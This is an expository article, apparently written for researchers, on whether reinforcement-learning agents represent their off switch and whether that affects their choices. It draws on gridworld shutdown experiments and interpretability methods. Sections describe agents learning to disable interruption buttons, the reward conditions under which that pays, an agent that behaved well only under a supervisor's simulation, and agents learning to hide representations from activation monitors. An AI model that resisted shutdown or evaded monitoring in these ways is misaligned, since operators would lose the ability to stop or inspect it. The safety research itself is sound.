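# Detecting whether an agent represents its off switch and whether the representation affects its decisions

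## What it means for an agent to represent an off switch

An off switch is any mechanism by which someone else can stop an agent or override its actions, such as a red button on a machine or a command that ends a program. People who depend on such a switch have reason to ask whether the agent's internal workings contain a record of it, and whether the agent's decisions depend on that record. For example, a warehouse robot's shortest route to the loading bay might run down a corridor with a red stop button on the wall. On about half of its trips, a worker presses the button to prevent a collision. After some weeks of training, the robot always takes a longer route that has no button. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a similar simulated warehouse in which the agent can also disable the stopping mechanism.

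The route alone does not show that the robot knows about the button and is avoiding it, because quite different internal processes would produce the same route. The robot may be following a habit. If every training run began at the same shelf and the warehouse never changed, a fixed sequence of turns was enough to earn more reward, and the network need not represent buttons at all. Or a patch of red in the camera image may make the robot less likely to steer towards it, in which case a red fire bucket would have the same effect as a stop button. Or the network may estimate how likely it is that someone will stop the robot in the corridor, and that estimate may affect which route the robot takes.

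An experimenter can tell some of these robots apart by their behaviour. If the button moves to the long route, the robot with the habit keeps to its old path while the other two switch to the corridor. If a red bucket then replaces the button, only the robot that reacts to colour still keeps away. But such tests exclude only the rules that someone has thought of. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, points out that a look-up table, a list of inputs paired with outputs, can reproduce any finite function that a more elaborate process computes. Good performance doesn't reveal the process either. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, mention image models that identified fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. To find out which process drives a particular robot, someone has to look inside it using mechanistic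 interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs.

### Policies, networks and activations

The robot was trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its surroundings and takes an action. The surroundings then change, and the agent receives a numerical reward, which may be negative. Researchers usually model this as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a reward function. Training adjusts the agent to collect more reward over an episode, or one run from start to finish.

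The result is a policy, π(a | s), which gives the probability of each action a in state s. Many agents also compute a value function, V(s), which estimates the total reward still to come from state s. If the robot's training has gone well, V is low at the mouth of the corridor because so many trips down it end early. But the network may have learned that this location is bad without representing the button that makes it so.

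In modern agents, a neural network computes the policy and often the value function too. The network is a stack of layers, each of which takes a list of numbers from the layer below, forms weighted sums of them and passes the results through a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In symbols, hₗ = ReLU(Wₗhₗ₋₁ + bₗ), where h₀ is the observation. Training sets the weights W and b, which then stay fixed, while the numbers h, called activations, change with every observation. *Understanding RL Vision* traces how objects detected in a hidden layer (one between input and output) influence the value function and policy of an agent that plays the platform game CoinRun. Because the weights are fixed after training, they can hold a standing tendency to turn left at the shelves, but a record of whether the off button works at this moment has to be in the activations.

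A layer with 500 units yields 500 activations at a time, which form a vector h, or a point in a space of 500 dimensions. Sharkey and colleagues explain that single units tend to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for a direction that represents the switch, meaning a vector w for which the weighted sum w · h is high when the switch works and low when it does not. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) uses the common name "features" for directions that encode an interpretable concept. Some evidence supports the working assumption that a concept lies along one direction, but it may not hold for a given agent.

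An off switch is sometimes out of view when it matters. If the robot passed a technician disconnecting the button twenty steps ago, a network that receives only the current camera image cannot use that information. A recurrent network can, because it passes some of its activations from one step to the next, and this recurrent memory is the natural place to look for a representation of the switch. Agents built on language models usually have no such memory and instead process the history of the episode again at each step.

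### Four things the agent might represent

The claim that an agent "represents its off switch" is ambiguous, and its different meanings call for different experiments. It could mean that the agent represents where the switch is. A robot could store the button's position as it stores the positions of shelves and walls, without representing that pressing the button would stop it.

An agent may represent whether the switch is armed, meaning whether triggering it would have any effect. A disconnected button can look exactly like a working one, so an agent that tracks this has to rely on another sign, such as a lamp or its memory of what the technician did.

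Predicting an interruption is different from representing the off switch. An agent can represent an armed switch and still have little reason to expect an interruption if nobody is near it. A robot might also predict from footsteps or the time of day that it is about to stop, without representing the device that stops it.

Finally, the agent may represent what pressing or disabling the switch would do. This knowledge takes the form of conditionals, such as "if someone presses the button, the robot stands still until the episode ends" and "if the button is disconnected, the corridor is safe." Most of the theoretical worry about off switches concerns this kind of knowledge. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an encyclopedia-style article on AI alignment, holds that an agent that reasons from consequences will by default resist being switched off once it can connect being switched off with the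 later failure of its goals. Riedl and Harrison (2017) describe a "big red button problem" in which a learning agent discovers that the kill switch reduces its long-term reward and so learns to disable it. The agent in their scenario does not strictly need to represent the conditional. Trial and error could strengthen the disabling action simply because more reward followed it, without the agent's activations representing why.

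In ordinary training these four may never vary separately. If the button is always red, always in the corridor and always armed, and workers press it at a constant rate, then any activation pattern that occurs with one of them occurs with all of them. The network gains nothing by representing them separately, and a researcher who finds a direction for "the switch" cannot tell which of the four it represents. The researcher can distinguish them by varying them independently, for instance by comparing two episodes that differ only in whether the button is connected.

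### Three criteria for a representation

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023) proposes three criteria for when a pattern of activations in a language-processing network represents a property. The pattern carries information about the property, the network uses that information to perform its task, and the activations can in principle misrepresent the property. Harding offers these criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition, and they can be applied to other agents too. They are stricter than common usage in machine learning, where researchers often call any intermediate activation a representation. Under that looser usage, a robot with a camera represents every button it sees, so asking whether it represents a visible off switch would be trivial.

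Mutual information is an exact measure of how much information an agent's activations carry about its off switch. Let Z be the state of the switch, armed or disarmed, and let h be the activations. Then I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h), where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the switch before observing the activations and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If the switch is armed in half of all episodes, H(Z) is one bit, so I(Z; h) ranges from zero, when the activations are unrelated to the switch, to one bit, when they fully determine its state. In practice, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts Z from h, and its success gives a lower bound on the mutual information.

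The criterion is easy to meet. If a lamp on the button glows when the button is armed, the camera image contains that information before the network has computed anything. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how several disciplines speak of representation, gives a similar example from the eye. The signal leaving the retina contains the identity of the object in view, but it needs much more processing before that information can guide behaviour. The review therefore distinguishes between information that is merely present, information in a usable format, and information that the system uses. In practice, a usable format often means one from which a linear readout can recover the information.

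Showing that an agent uses a representation requires an intervention. Harding's test is to reduce the information that the activations carry about the property, leave everything else in them unchanged, and see whether performance gets worse in the way one would expect. In her paper's example, a model must continue "the man with the children" with a verb. If the model uses the number of the subject, removing that information should leave it uncertain between "is" and "are". If it switches to "was" instead, the experimenter has damaged something other than number. For the robot, erasing the information about whether the button is armed or disarmed should make it choose its route without regard to the button's state. If it starts hitting shelves, the intervention has damaged its representation of its surroundings, and the experiment can't show whether it uses its representation of the switch.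 In a hall with no stop button, the same intervention should have no effect.

The criterion of misrepresentation is meant to distinguish an agent with a false belief, which has made a mistake, from a thermometer in a warm room, which has not. Suppose the stop button is disconnected and the robot still takes a detour to avoid it. If the robot's activations encode the button as armed, changing them to encode "disarmed" should make it take the corridor. If they encode nothing about whether the button is armed, there is no error to correct, and the detour must have some other cause. Whether a state is mistaken also depends on what we take its function to be. A direction that responds to both stop buttons and fire buckets makes no error if its function is to detect red objects, but it does if its function is to detect stop buttons. Baker and colleagues add that some errors are useful, since an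 animal that flees from harmless shadows loses less than one that fails to flee from a predator. A robot that loses little by taking a detour and much by being stopped might likewise encode too many buttons as armed, and a researcher who looked only for an accurate record could miss this representation.

Yetman drops the criterion of misrepresentation because accuracy and success do not go together closely enough. A map of Toronto that has only the highways right will still serve a driver who keeps to the highways. Yetman also objects that Harding ties each representation to one task, whereas a representation should help explain behaviour across all the tasks to which its content is relevant, and should keep that behaviour steady when circumstances change slightly. For off switches, this second objection seems more important, because a result that holds for a single floor plan is of limited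 help to someone who relies on a stop button and wants to know what the robot will do when the warehouse changes. Testing for misrepresentation is still worthwhile, since an agent's consistent errors about its switch show which of the four things it has been tracking. *Representation biases* (2025) notes that many neuroscientists take a pragmatic approach and accept a pattern of activity as a representation when they can reliably decode the content from it and when changing it changes behaviour as expected.

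### The four possible findings

For a given fact about the switch, an agent can have one of four results, depending on its outward behaviour and on two of the criteria, information and use.

A robot may both represent the switch and use that representation, in which case its activations distinguish armed from disarmed and its choices change when someone erases the distinction. Such an agent can behave one way while the switch works and another once it fails, so months of good conduct under a working switch are weak evidence of how it will behave with a broken one. It may also cope with a button in a place it has never seen, which a habit could not do. The representation also gives operators something to monitor. A robot that slows down near an armed button so that a worker can reach it is using the representation too, so use does not imply resistance. Resistance, in turn, does not establish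 a motive of self-preservation. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), an experiment in which a small language model chooses between continuing and stopping in invented scenarios, classifies the choice to continue as a self-preservation-like response but states that it does not demonstrate such a motive.

An agent may represent its off switch without using that representation in its decisions. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap for the best move in a maze. They had three language models navigate five-by-five mazes and trained a linear readout to identify the best move from the models' activations. Depending on the model, the readout picked the best move while the model chose a worse one in 34.2 to 58.3 per cent of states; the reverse happened in at most 1.8 per cent. These figures show that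 models can often choose a worse move even when their activations contain information about the best one. They don't show that the models knew better in any strong sense, because a trained readout may extract more information from the activations than the rest of the network does.

An unused record of the switch does no harm today, but the agent may come to use it. Baker and colleagues imagine a rat in a maze for which the texture of the walls is irrelevant until its task changes to climbing out. Similarly, further training, or a new task in which the switch is an obstacle, could lead the agent to use its existing record in its decisions. This might happen faster than if the agent had to learn about the switch from scratch.

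The robot with the habit avoids its off switch without representing it. For the worker in the corridor, the practical result is the same as with a calculating robot, since the robot is never where the button is, but the remedy is different. Monitoring the robot's activations for signs of the switch would not reveal the problem, while changing the floor plan or retraining the robot on varied layouts might fix it. It is also hard to establish that a robot does not represent its switch because, as Baker and colleagues observe, failing to decode something in one format does not rule out that it is present in another.

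In the remaining case, the agent neither represents the off switch nor avoids it. An operator would hope for this result, but it applies only to the fact and situations tested. An agent that does not represent whether its switch is armed may still forecast interruptions. It may also be indifferent only because it does not know what the switch does, in which case the test does not show how it would act if it found out.

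### Where the question stands in research

At the end of 2022, Neel Nanda began publishing a list of 200 open problems in interpretability. He opens the instalment on reinforcement learning, *200 COP in MI*, by asking how far such agents model their environment and how far they are "a big bundle of learned heuristics", and whether they form internal goals and plans. One of its 21 numbered problems concerns an agent trained on CoinRun with the coin always in the same position. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran to the old spot but otherwise played correctly, so its behaviour is ambiguous in the same way as the warehouse robot's. Other problems include searching for plans in agents that seem to have learned to plan without instruction, and reverse-engineering a small network trained on a gridworld, a simple world of square cells. None of the problems mentions an off switch.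 Nanda had seen little work in the area and warned that these were "fairly uninformed takes".

Researchers have since studied some of the items on the list. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses linear probes on an agent's recurrent memory to read its future moves in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) also tests whether the network uses what the probe finds, since a successful probe does not show that it does. The field remains small. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) finds relatively little interpretability work on robots, and *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* describes existing work on sequential decisions as limited to toy environments or static settings.

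Most research on shutdown has measured behaviour rather than internal representations. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes agents that Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained in gridworlds with shutdown buttons and scored on whether they favoured longer episodes over shorter ones. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses language models as the agents in the off-switch gridworld of 2017. No published study appears to have located a representation of the off switch in a reinforcement learning agent's activations and tested whether the agent's decisions depend on it. The closest in design is perhaps *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026), in which the experimenters edit a trained agent's activations to change which of two routes to its goal it prefers, though neither route has an off switch.

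## When training gives an agent a reason to track its off switch

Training changes a network in whatever direction has brought more reward, so an agent is more likely to learn to represent its off switch if doing so would increase its reward. Whether it would depends on how much reward an interruption takes away, whether the learning algorithm counts that loss, and whether the state of the switch varies between episodes.

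### The off-switch gridworld

Leike and colleagues simulate a warehouse as a small grid in which the agent moves one cell at a time and loses one point per step. Reaching the goal earns 50 points and ends the episode, which otherwise ends after 100 steps. The shortest route runs through a corridor with an interruption cell, which acts as the off switch. In half of all episodes, the environment freezes the agent there, and the agent keeps losing a point per step until the episode ends. A button off to one side disables the interruption for the rest of the episode.

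In the code that Leike and colleagues published, a random draw at the start of each episode determines whether an interruption will happen, and the agent's observation doesn't show the result. The observation does show when the agent has pressed the button, because the interruption cell disappears from the grid and a row of button symbols appears along the top edge.

The experimenters trained two agents, A2C and Rainbow. A2C adjusts its policy directly, according to how well recent actions turned out. Rainbow, an extension of Q-learning, estimates the value of each action and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. Both had small networks with two hidden layers of 100 units and trained for a million steps. The experimenters repeated each training run with 20 random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs, mainly because A2C tends to be unstable. A2C learned to press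 the button, while Rainbow learned to walk straight through the corridor.

A2C's route also implies that its activations distinguish an armed switch from a disarmed one and that its choices depend on the distinction. The shortest way to the goal via the button goes three cells down, two back up and then left along the corridor. The agent passes through two cells twice, and in each it has to move down on the first visit and in another direction on the second. A2C's network has no memory, so it can do this reliably only by responding to the changed picture. But the network may use the row of symbols merely as a cue to turn round, without any estimate of how an interruption would affect its reward.

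Leike and colleagues measured safety as the total reward from only the episodes in which no interruption was due. An agent that takes the detour loses four points on this measure. A comment in the code describes a loophole. An agent that could correctly predict interruptions could avoid them by taking the detour only when one was due, and still get a perfect safety score.

### When disabling the switch pays

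Let R be the return (total reward) from the direct route without an interruption, p the probability of an interruption, L the return lost if one happens, and c the return lost by detouring to the button. The expected return is R − pL for the direct route and R − c for the route via the button. Disabling the switch therefore gives the higher expected return when pL > c.

The numbers come from demonstrations recorded in the code. The direct route takes 8 steps and returns 42, the route via the button takes 12 steps and returns 38, and an interrupted episode returns −100. So c is 4, L is 142 and, with p at one half, pL is 71. The direct route returns −29 on average, which is 67 points worse than pressing the button. Disabling would give the higher average return for any p above 4/142, or about 2.8 per cent, so an interruption on one trip in thirty would be enough.

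The result does not depend much on the details. Both agents discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, which reduces L to about 102 and raises c to about 5.5. Disabling the switch still increases expected reward once p exceeds roughly 5 per cent. If an interruption ended the episode instead of leaving the agent to lose points, the threshold would be about 9 per cent.

L can also be negative. An agent that expects only losses from continuing would gain from being interrupted, so it has a reason to seek interruption. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an earlier design that heads for its shutdown state as soon as it can, and calls it "suicidal". Such an agent has as much reason to track its off switch as one that resists shutdown.

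### How the learning rule treats an interrupted step

The same inequality applied to A2C and Rainbow, but only A2C behaved as predicted, because the two algorithms learn differently from a step on which the environment overrides the agent's action.

Q-learning maintains an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step it moves this estimate towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where r is the reward just received, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next state and the maximum is over all actions a′ available in s′. A related algorithm, Sarsa, uses r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next. Q-learning is called off-policy because it estimates the value of the best behaviour, even if the agent is behaving differently, while Sarsa is called on-policy because it estimates the value of the behaviour the agent is following.

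The gridworld implements an interruption by replacing the agent's chosen action with "up", which runs it into a wall. Suppose that, without discounting, the path from the interruption cell to the goal is worth 45 points. Under Q-learning, an interrupted step changes only the estimate for "up", because that is the action the agent executed. The target for "up" is −1 + 45 = 44, since "left" remains the best next action, with a value of 45. Entering the interruption cell therefore keeps a value of 44 however often interruptions happen, and the trip to the button appears to waste four steps.

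Under Sarsa, the next action in an interrupted episode is "up", repeated until time runs out, and the estimate for "up" sinks to about −95. In half of all episodes, Sarsa passes this value back to the previous cell, so the estimated value of entering the interruption cell becomes about −26, and pressing the button becomes the better choice.

Rainbow's indifference depended on which action's estimate it updated after an interruption. Leike and colleagues had to change their implementation to update the estimate for "up", the executed action, rather than "left", the action the agent had proposed. Without the change, the losses from interrupted episodes would have lowered the estimate for "left", as if the corridor itself sometimes prevented the agent from moving left.

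This behaviour matches a theoretical prediction. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong modelled an interruption as the temporary replacement of an agent's policy by another. Roughly, they call an agent safely interruptible if, despite interruptions during training, it learns to act as if there will be no more. They proved that Q-learning has this property if interruptions leave the agent enough room to explore. They also proved that ordinary Sarsa lacks the property but a modified version has it. Policy-gradient methods such as A2C also lack the property in their usual form.

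### Agents whose actions are modified

Langlois and Everitt (2021) showed in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that whether an agent learns off-policy or on-policy does not determine whether it ignores its off switch, although the results above suggest that only off-policy agents do. They extended the Markov decision process with a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that the environment executes action a in state s when the agent's policy is π. Normally P_A equals π(a | s). With an off switch, P_A can assign all the probability to "stay put", whatever the policy prescribes.

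Sarsa has two versions in this setting. "Empirical" Sarsa learns from the next action the environment executes. "Virtual" Sarsa learns from an action drawn from the agent's own policy, even if the environment overrides it. Both are on-policy. Langlois and Everitt tested them in a slightly altered off-switch gridworld, along with Q-learning and an evolution strategy, which tries many policies and keeps those that get the most reward.

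| Algorithm | What it learns from after each step or episode | Disables the off switch |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best action available in the next state | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | An action drawn from the agent's own policy | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | The action the environment executes | Yes |
| Evolution strategy | The total reward of the episode | Yes |

All the final policies for a given algorithm agreed. Virtual Sarsa's result is less certain than the others because individual runs fluctuated between the two strategies during training. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to their fixed learning rate. Their proofs support the pattern, however, by showing that with enough exploration, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge on the values that would be correct if the environment never modified any action.

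The agents in this experiment were tables of numbers, with separate entries for each combination of the agent's position and the button's state. So even the agents that left the switch alone had full information about whether it was armed, which shows that an algorithm can remove the incentive to disable a switch without removing that information.

This kind of indifference can also lead an agent to accept harmful changes to its behaviour. In a second gridworld, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which the environment replaced 90 per cent of its actions with random ones. The algorithms that ignored the off switch drank the whisky because they ignored this modification too.

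Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways an agent can evade a modification. It can steer the environment towards states where the modification matters less, for instance by disabling a switch in advance, or it can change its policy to avoid triggering the modification. In one of their experiments, a supervisor first simulated the agent's policy and aborted the real task if the policy exploited a flaw during the simulation. An agent trained with an evolution strategy learned to behave well in simulation and exploit the flaw in reality. A Q-learning agent exploited the flaw in both, so the supervisor kept stopping it.

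The same model covers a supervisor who inspects a network's activations and lets the agent proceed only if they look acceptable. Algorithms that maximise total reward would then favour policies whose activations pass the inspection. This is a reason to keep any search for a representation of the switch separate from training. Otherwise the agent may learn to represent the switch in a form the search doesn't find.

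The theory is least complete for the algorithms most relevant to neural agents. Its convergence proofs apply only to tabular algorithms, and in a further experiment REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, behaved differently from the other four algorithms. Langlois and Everitt left an exact account of REINFORCE's behavior to future work. A2C's pressing the button is currently the best evidence on how policy-gradient methods respond to off switches.

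### Uncertainty about what the human wants

So far, the agent's only reason to track its switch has been to evade it. *The Off-Switch Game*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2016, describes an agent with a reason to keep the switch working. A robot can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide whether to switch it off. The human knows the action's value to them, U. The robot has only a probability distribution over U, and it aims to do what is best for the human.

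Acting at once is worth E[U], the expected value of U, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. This is never less than either alternative. If U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, acting at once is worth 2, but waiting is worth 6 because the human prevents the bad outcome.

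The advantage of waiting depends on the robot's uncertainty and the human's judgement. A robot that is certain of U gains nothing by waiting, so its reason to defer weakens as it learns what the human wants. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, and acting at once is better when e exceeds 0.4.

Such a robot also needs to know whether the switch works, because its best choice depends on this even though it has no incentive to avoid interruption. If the odds are reversed, so that U is +10 with probability 0.4 and −10 with probability 0.6, a robot with a working switch should wait, which is worth 4. With a broken switch, the action goes ahead if the robot waits, which is worth −2, so the robot should shut itself down, which is worth 0.

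### Training for neutrality about episode length

Another approach changes the reward so that the agent has no preference about when it stops. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) set out to train agents that prefer one episode to another only if both have the same length, a condition that *Revisiting the shutdown problem* states for any two histories. Such an agent may prefer three coins in ten steps to two in ten steps, but it has no preference between stopping after ten steps and stopping after twenty.

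In the gridworlds used for this work, the agent collects coins until it shuts down, and it can lengthen the episode by stepping on a button. The reward function, DReST, rewards the agent for collecting coins but reduces the reward when the agent repeats an episode length. If the agent cannot remember which lengths it chose, it does best by choosing at random. The researchers score the agent for neutrality, which is highest when it chooses every available length with equal probability, and for usefulness, which measures how many coins it collects relative to the most it could have collected in an episode of that length.

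Thornley and colleagues found that simple agents learned to be both useful and neutral, and called this "some initial evidence" that the method could work for advanced agents. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the training to deep reinforcement learning agents and two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* reports that their agents scored close to the maximum for both usefulness and neutrality in gridworlds.

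A neutral agent in such a gridworld still presses the button that delays shutdown in about half of all episodes. The case for calling it shutdownable rests on the further argument that an agent with no preference between episode lengths has no reason to give up anything to make one length more likely. The scores do not test this directly, because an agent could choose each length equally often when it can reach the button without losing coins, yet still give up coins to reach the button when it has to.

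A neutral agent may also need to represent its off switch in order to be useful. Suppose a valuable coin lies eight steps away and the agent will stop after five unless it has pressed the button. Whether it should set out for the coin depends on whether it has pressed the button. A neutral agent should therefore track the button's state to plan which coins to collect, while showing no tendency to press the button or leave it alone. To check for neutrality by examining the agent's internals, an experimenter would have to find out which decisions the representation affects.

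### Response incentives

*Agent Incentives* (Tom Everitt, Ryan Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines precisely when an agent has a reason to react to something. It represents the agent's problem as a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show which variables affect the agent's decision and its reward. A policy responds to a variable X if some change to X would change the decision. There is a response incentive on X if every optimal policy responds to X.

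Langlois and Everitt state a necessary condition for a response incentive on a variable that the agent can observe and that nothing else in the diagram affects. One causal path from the variable to the reward must pass through the agent's decision, and another must not. Suppose a technician connects the off switch in only some episodes, and a lamp shows which. The state of the switch affects the robot's reward directly, by determining whether the robot can be stopped, and also through the lamp and the robot's choice of route. The graph therefore allows a response incentive, but whether there is one depends on the sizes of pL and c. If pL is smaller than c, the direct route is best whether or not the switch is connected, so the robot can ignore the lamp.

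The gridworld gives an agent only a weak incentive to track the switch. Suppose the switch is armed in half of all episodes. An agent that reads the lamp and presses the button only when necessary averages a return of 40. An agent that always presses the button averages 38, and one that never does averages 6.5. Almost all of the gain therefore comes from learning to press the button, and learning to check whether pressing is necessary adds only two points. In general, if the switch is armed in a fraction q of episodes and pL exceeds c, tracking it adds the smaller of (1 − q)c and q(pL − c) to the return, which is always less than the c points lost by taking the detour. If the detour took away 30 points, the gain from tracking would rise from two points to 15.

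In the original gridworld, the switch is armed at the start of every episode, so its initial state gives the agent nothing to respond to. The agent still has a reason to change a variable to get more reward, which Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive. An agent can act on this incentive out of habit.

Knowing an agent's incentives also doesn't establish what goes on inside its network. Langlois and Everitt use a response to P_A to mean that the learning algorithm produces a different policy if the off switch works differently. The algorithm responds over the whole course of training, so each resulting policy could still be a fixed habit that involves no representation of the switch.

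### What the world-model theorems imply

Some recent theorems appear to close this gap by showing that sufficiently capable agents must contain a model of their environment. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt prove that if an agent adapts its decisions to a wide range of changes in its environment and stays close to optimal under all of them, it must have learned an approximate causal model of the variables that affect its reward. The closer the agent is to optimal, the more accurate the model must be.

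The proof rests on the idea that an observer can infer what an agent has learned from where its choices change. In the off-switch gridworld, a perfectly adaptive agent would change from the direct route to the detour when p rises above 2.8 per cent. An observer who found this threshold could calculate the ratio of c to L. An observer who finds enough such thresholds can recover the whole causal model.

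Two assumptions limit what the theorem implies about off switches. The first is that no single action is best under every change, which fails if the detour is always worthwhile. The second is that the agent's decision does not affect the reward through other variables in the environment. This excludes the most concerning case, in which the agent disables the switch and so changes what happens later.

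In 2025, Richens and colleagues proved that, for an agent that takes sequences of actions, the environment's transition probabilities can be estimated from the agent's policy alone. The agent must be able to pursue many different goals, including long chains of subgoals, with a bounded failure rate. Their procedure offers the agent carefully designed choices between goals and infers the probabilities from what it chooses. The estimates become more accurate as the agent handles longer chains, but the guarantee doesn't hold for an agent that looks only one step ahead.

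A transition model of this kind would include the probability of being stopped in the corridor with the switch armed and with it disarmed, which is close to the conditional knowledge that worries theorists. But the proof assumes that the agent observes the full state, so it doesn't cover a hidden switch. It also assumes that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, so it doesn't cover a permanent shutdown. For the proof to apply, the state would have to include whether the switch is armed, interruptions would have to be temporary, someone would have to be able to re-arm the switch, and the agent would have to be competent at goals whose success depends on the switch. The gridworld agents of 2017 had one goal and one layout, so neither theorem applies to them.

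Even where the assumptions hold, the theorems show only that an observer can extract the model from the agent's behaviour, not where it is in the network or what form it takes. A large enough look-up table could satisfy the theorems, and so could a network that spreads the information over many units in a way no linear probe can read.

### Which agents should track the switch

An agent has the clearest reason to track its off switch when its algorithm accounts for the reward lost to interruptions and the switch is armed in only some episodes. A detour around the switch must earn more reward than the direct route when the switch is armed, and less when it is not. Such an agent should represent whether the switch is armed and choose its route accordingly. A robot that is uncertain about human preferences, or one trained to be neutral about episode length, should also track the switch, but the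 representation should affect different decisions.

An agent doesn't need such a record if the switch never changes, because its weights can absorb a constant risk. Q-learning that updates on executed actions also gives an agent no reason to evade an interruption. The agent's network may still represent the switch without that representation affecting its decisions, for example because the interruption cell is part of the image it processes. It would be useful to compare a Q-learning agent with a policy-gradient agent trained in the same gridworld, since both would see the same switch but only the policy-gradient agent would gain from disabling it.

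Agents that meet an off switch for the first time after training are harder to predict. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) contains a theorem about this case. Suppose that an agent enters situations it never saw in training, so its training rewards give no information about them. A goal that makes shutdown the best choice there must assign more reward to the shutdown state than to any state the agent could keep revisiting. Swapping the shutdown state's reward with that of one of these other states gives a goal that fits the training data equally well but favours staying on. With n such states, there are n goals of this kind for every goal that favours shutdown, so the agent would avoid shutdown in at least n/(n + 1) of cases. The theorem assumes that the agent can tell which action leads to shutdown, but an agent that has never met a switch would have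 to recognise one from whatever else it had learned.

An incentive is evidence about what an optimal agent would do, but trained agents are often not optimal. Leike and colleagues needed a lot of tuning before their agents maximised even the visible reward in these small grids. When tracking the switch adds only two points out of 40, training can easily produce an agent that always presses the button.

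## Searching a network without labels, and why a button is easily missed

An agent's incentives can suggest whether it is likely to track an off switch, but researchers have to examine its network to find out whether it does. Nobody knows in advance which layer would represent the switch or what that representation would look like. Researchers can therefore start without labels. They record the network's activations as the agent acts, split them into components, and then work out what each component responds to. This approach has worked for objects that an agent can see, but an off switch is harder to find.

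### The CoinRun agent

In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Jacob Hilton and colleagues examined an agent trained on CoinRun, a game that generates a new level for every episode. The agent runs and jumps past buzzsaws, moving enemies and chasms, and receives a fixed reward for reaching the coin at the end. They trained the agent's network for about two billion steps. The network was convolutional, meaning it applied the same small filters at every position in an image, and it had no memory. Its only input was a 64 × 64 colour image, with the agent's speed painted into the top left corner as shaded squares. Since the coin is the only source of reward, the value function V estimates the time-discounted probability that the agent will complete the level. The trained agent failed about one level in 200.

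The researchers did almost all of their analysis on the third of the network's five convolutional layers, because they found few interpretable components elsewhere. This layer has 32 channels, each of which is a grid of numbers showing how strongly one filter responds at each position in the image.

Feature visualisation is one way to interpret a channel. It starts with an image of random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels, following the gradient, to maximise the channel's response. This can produce recognisable shapes with image classifiers, but with the CoinRun agent it produced featureless clouds of colour for every layer after the first. The researchers tried shifting the image at random during the process, penalising extreme colours and retraining the agent on a version of the game with randomly generated graphics, but nothing noticeably helped. They think this is because CoinRun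 requires little visual ability. A few pixels are enough to identify a buzzsaw, and a filter that relies on them works well on images from the game but responds unpredictably to the far wider range of images the procedure can generate.

Real images from the game were more informative. Hilton and colleagues passed a few thousand of them through the network and arranged the activations in a table, M, with a row for each position in each image and a column for each channel. They applied non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates M by the product WH of two smaller tables with no negative entries. Each row of H is a direction, or weighted mixture of channels, and W records how strongly each direction is present at each position. For each direction, the researchers looked at the image patches where it was strongest and wrote a label by hand. Some labels were simple, such as "coin", and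 others were guesses, such as "buzzsaw obstacle or platform". Even a label that looks obvious can be incomplete. For example, a direction that responded to coins also responded to the speed display when the agent was running right at full speed.

### Attribution to the value function

A network can respond to something without that response affecting its output. Attribution methods estimate how much each activation contributes to a given output, in this case V. Let A(x) be the layer's activations for an image x, and let F be the rest of the network, so that V(x) = F(A(x)). The simplest method multiplies each activation by the sensitivity of F to it, but this sensitivity can change as the activation grows. Hilton and colleagues therefore used integrated gradients, which averages the sensitivity while scaling the activations up from zero to their actual values:

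attribution = A(x) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα

Here ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. In practice, the researchers averaged over ten values of α. The attributions add up to V(x) − F(0), so the method divides the whole estimate among the activations. An activation with a positive attribution raises the predicted chance of success.

The researchers then separated the positive attributions from the negative ones and factorised these instead of the activations. This picked out the objects that mattered most to the agent, including buzzsaws, coins and enemies moving left. It also explained some of the agent's errors. V once rose from 95 to 98 per cent for a single step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background looked like a coin. Another time it fell from 94 to 85 per cent because the agent's own crouching figure activated the buzzsaw direction. Harding's criterion of misrepresentation requires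 errors like these. In the second case, the buzzsaw direction was active when no buzzsaw was there, and the value estimate fell as if there had been one.

Attributions sometimes have an unexpected sign. Hilton and colleagues suspect that this happens when two things usually appear together, such as a coin and a long wall at the end of a level. If V needs to rise by two points there, the network could add one point for each, or add three for the wall and subtract one for the coin, with much the same result. Similarly, if a stop button always hangs in the same corridor, the attribution might assign the whole expected loss to the corridor's walls and none to the button.

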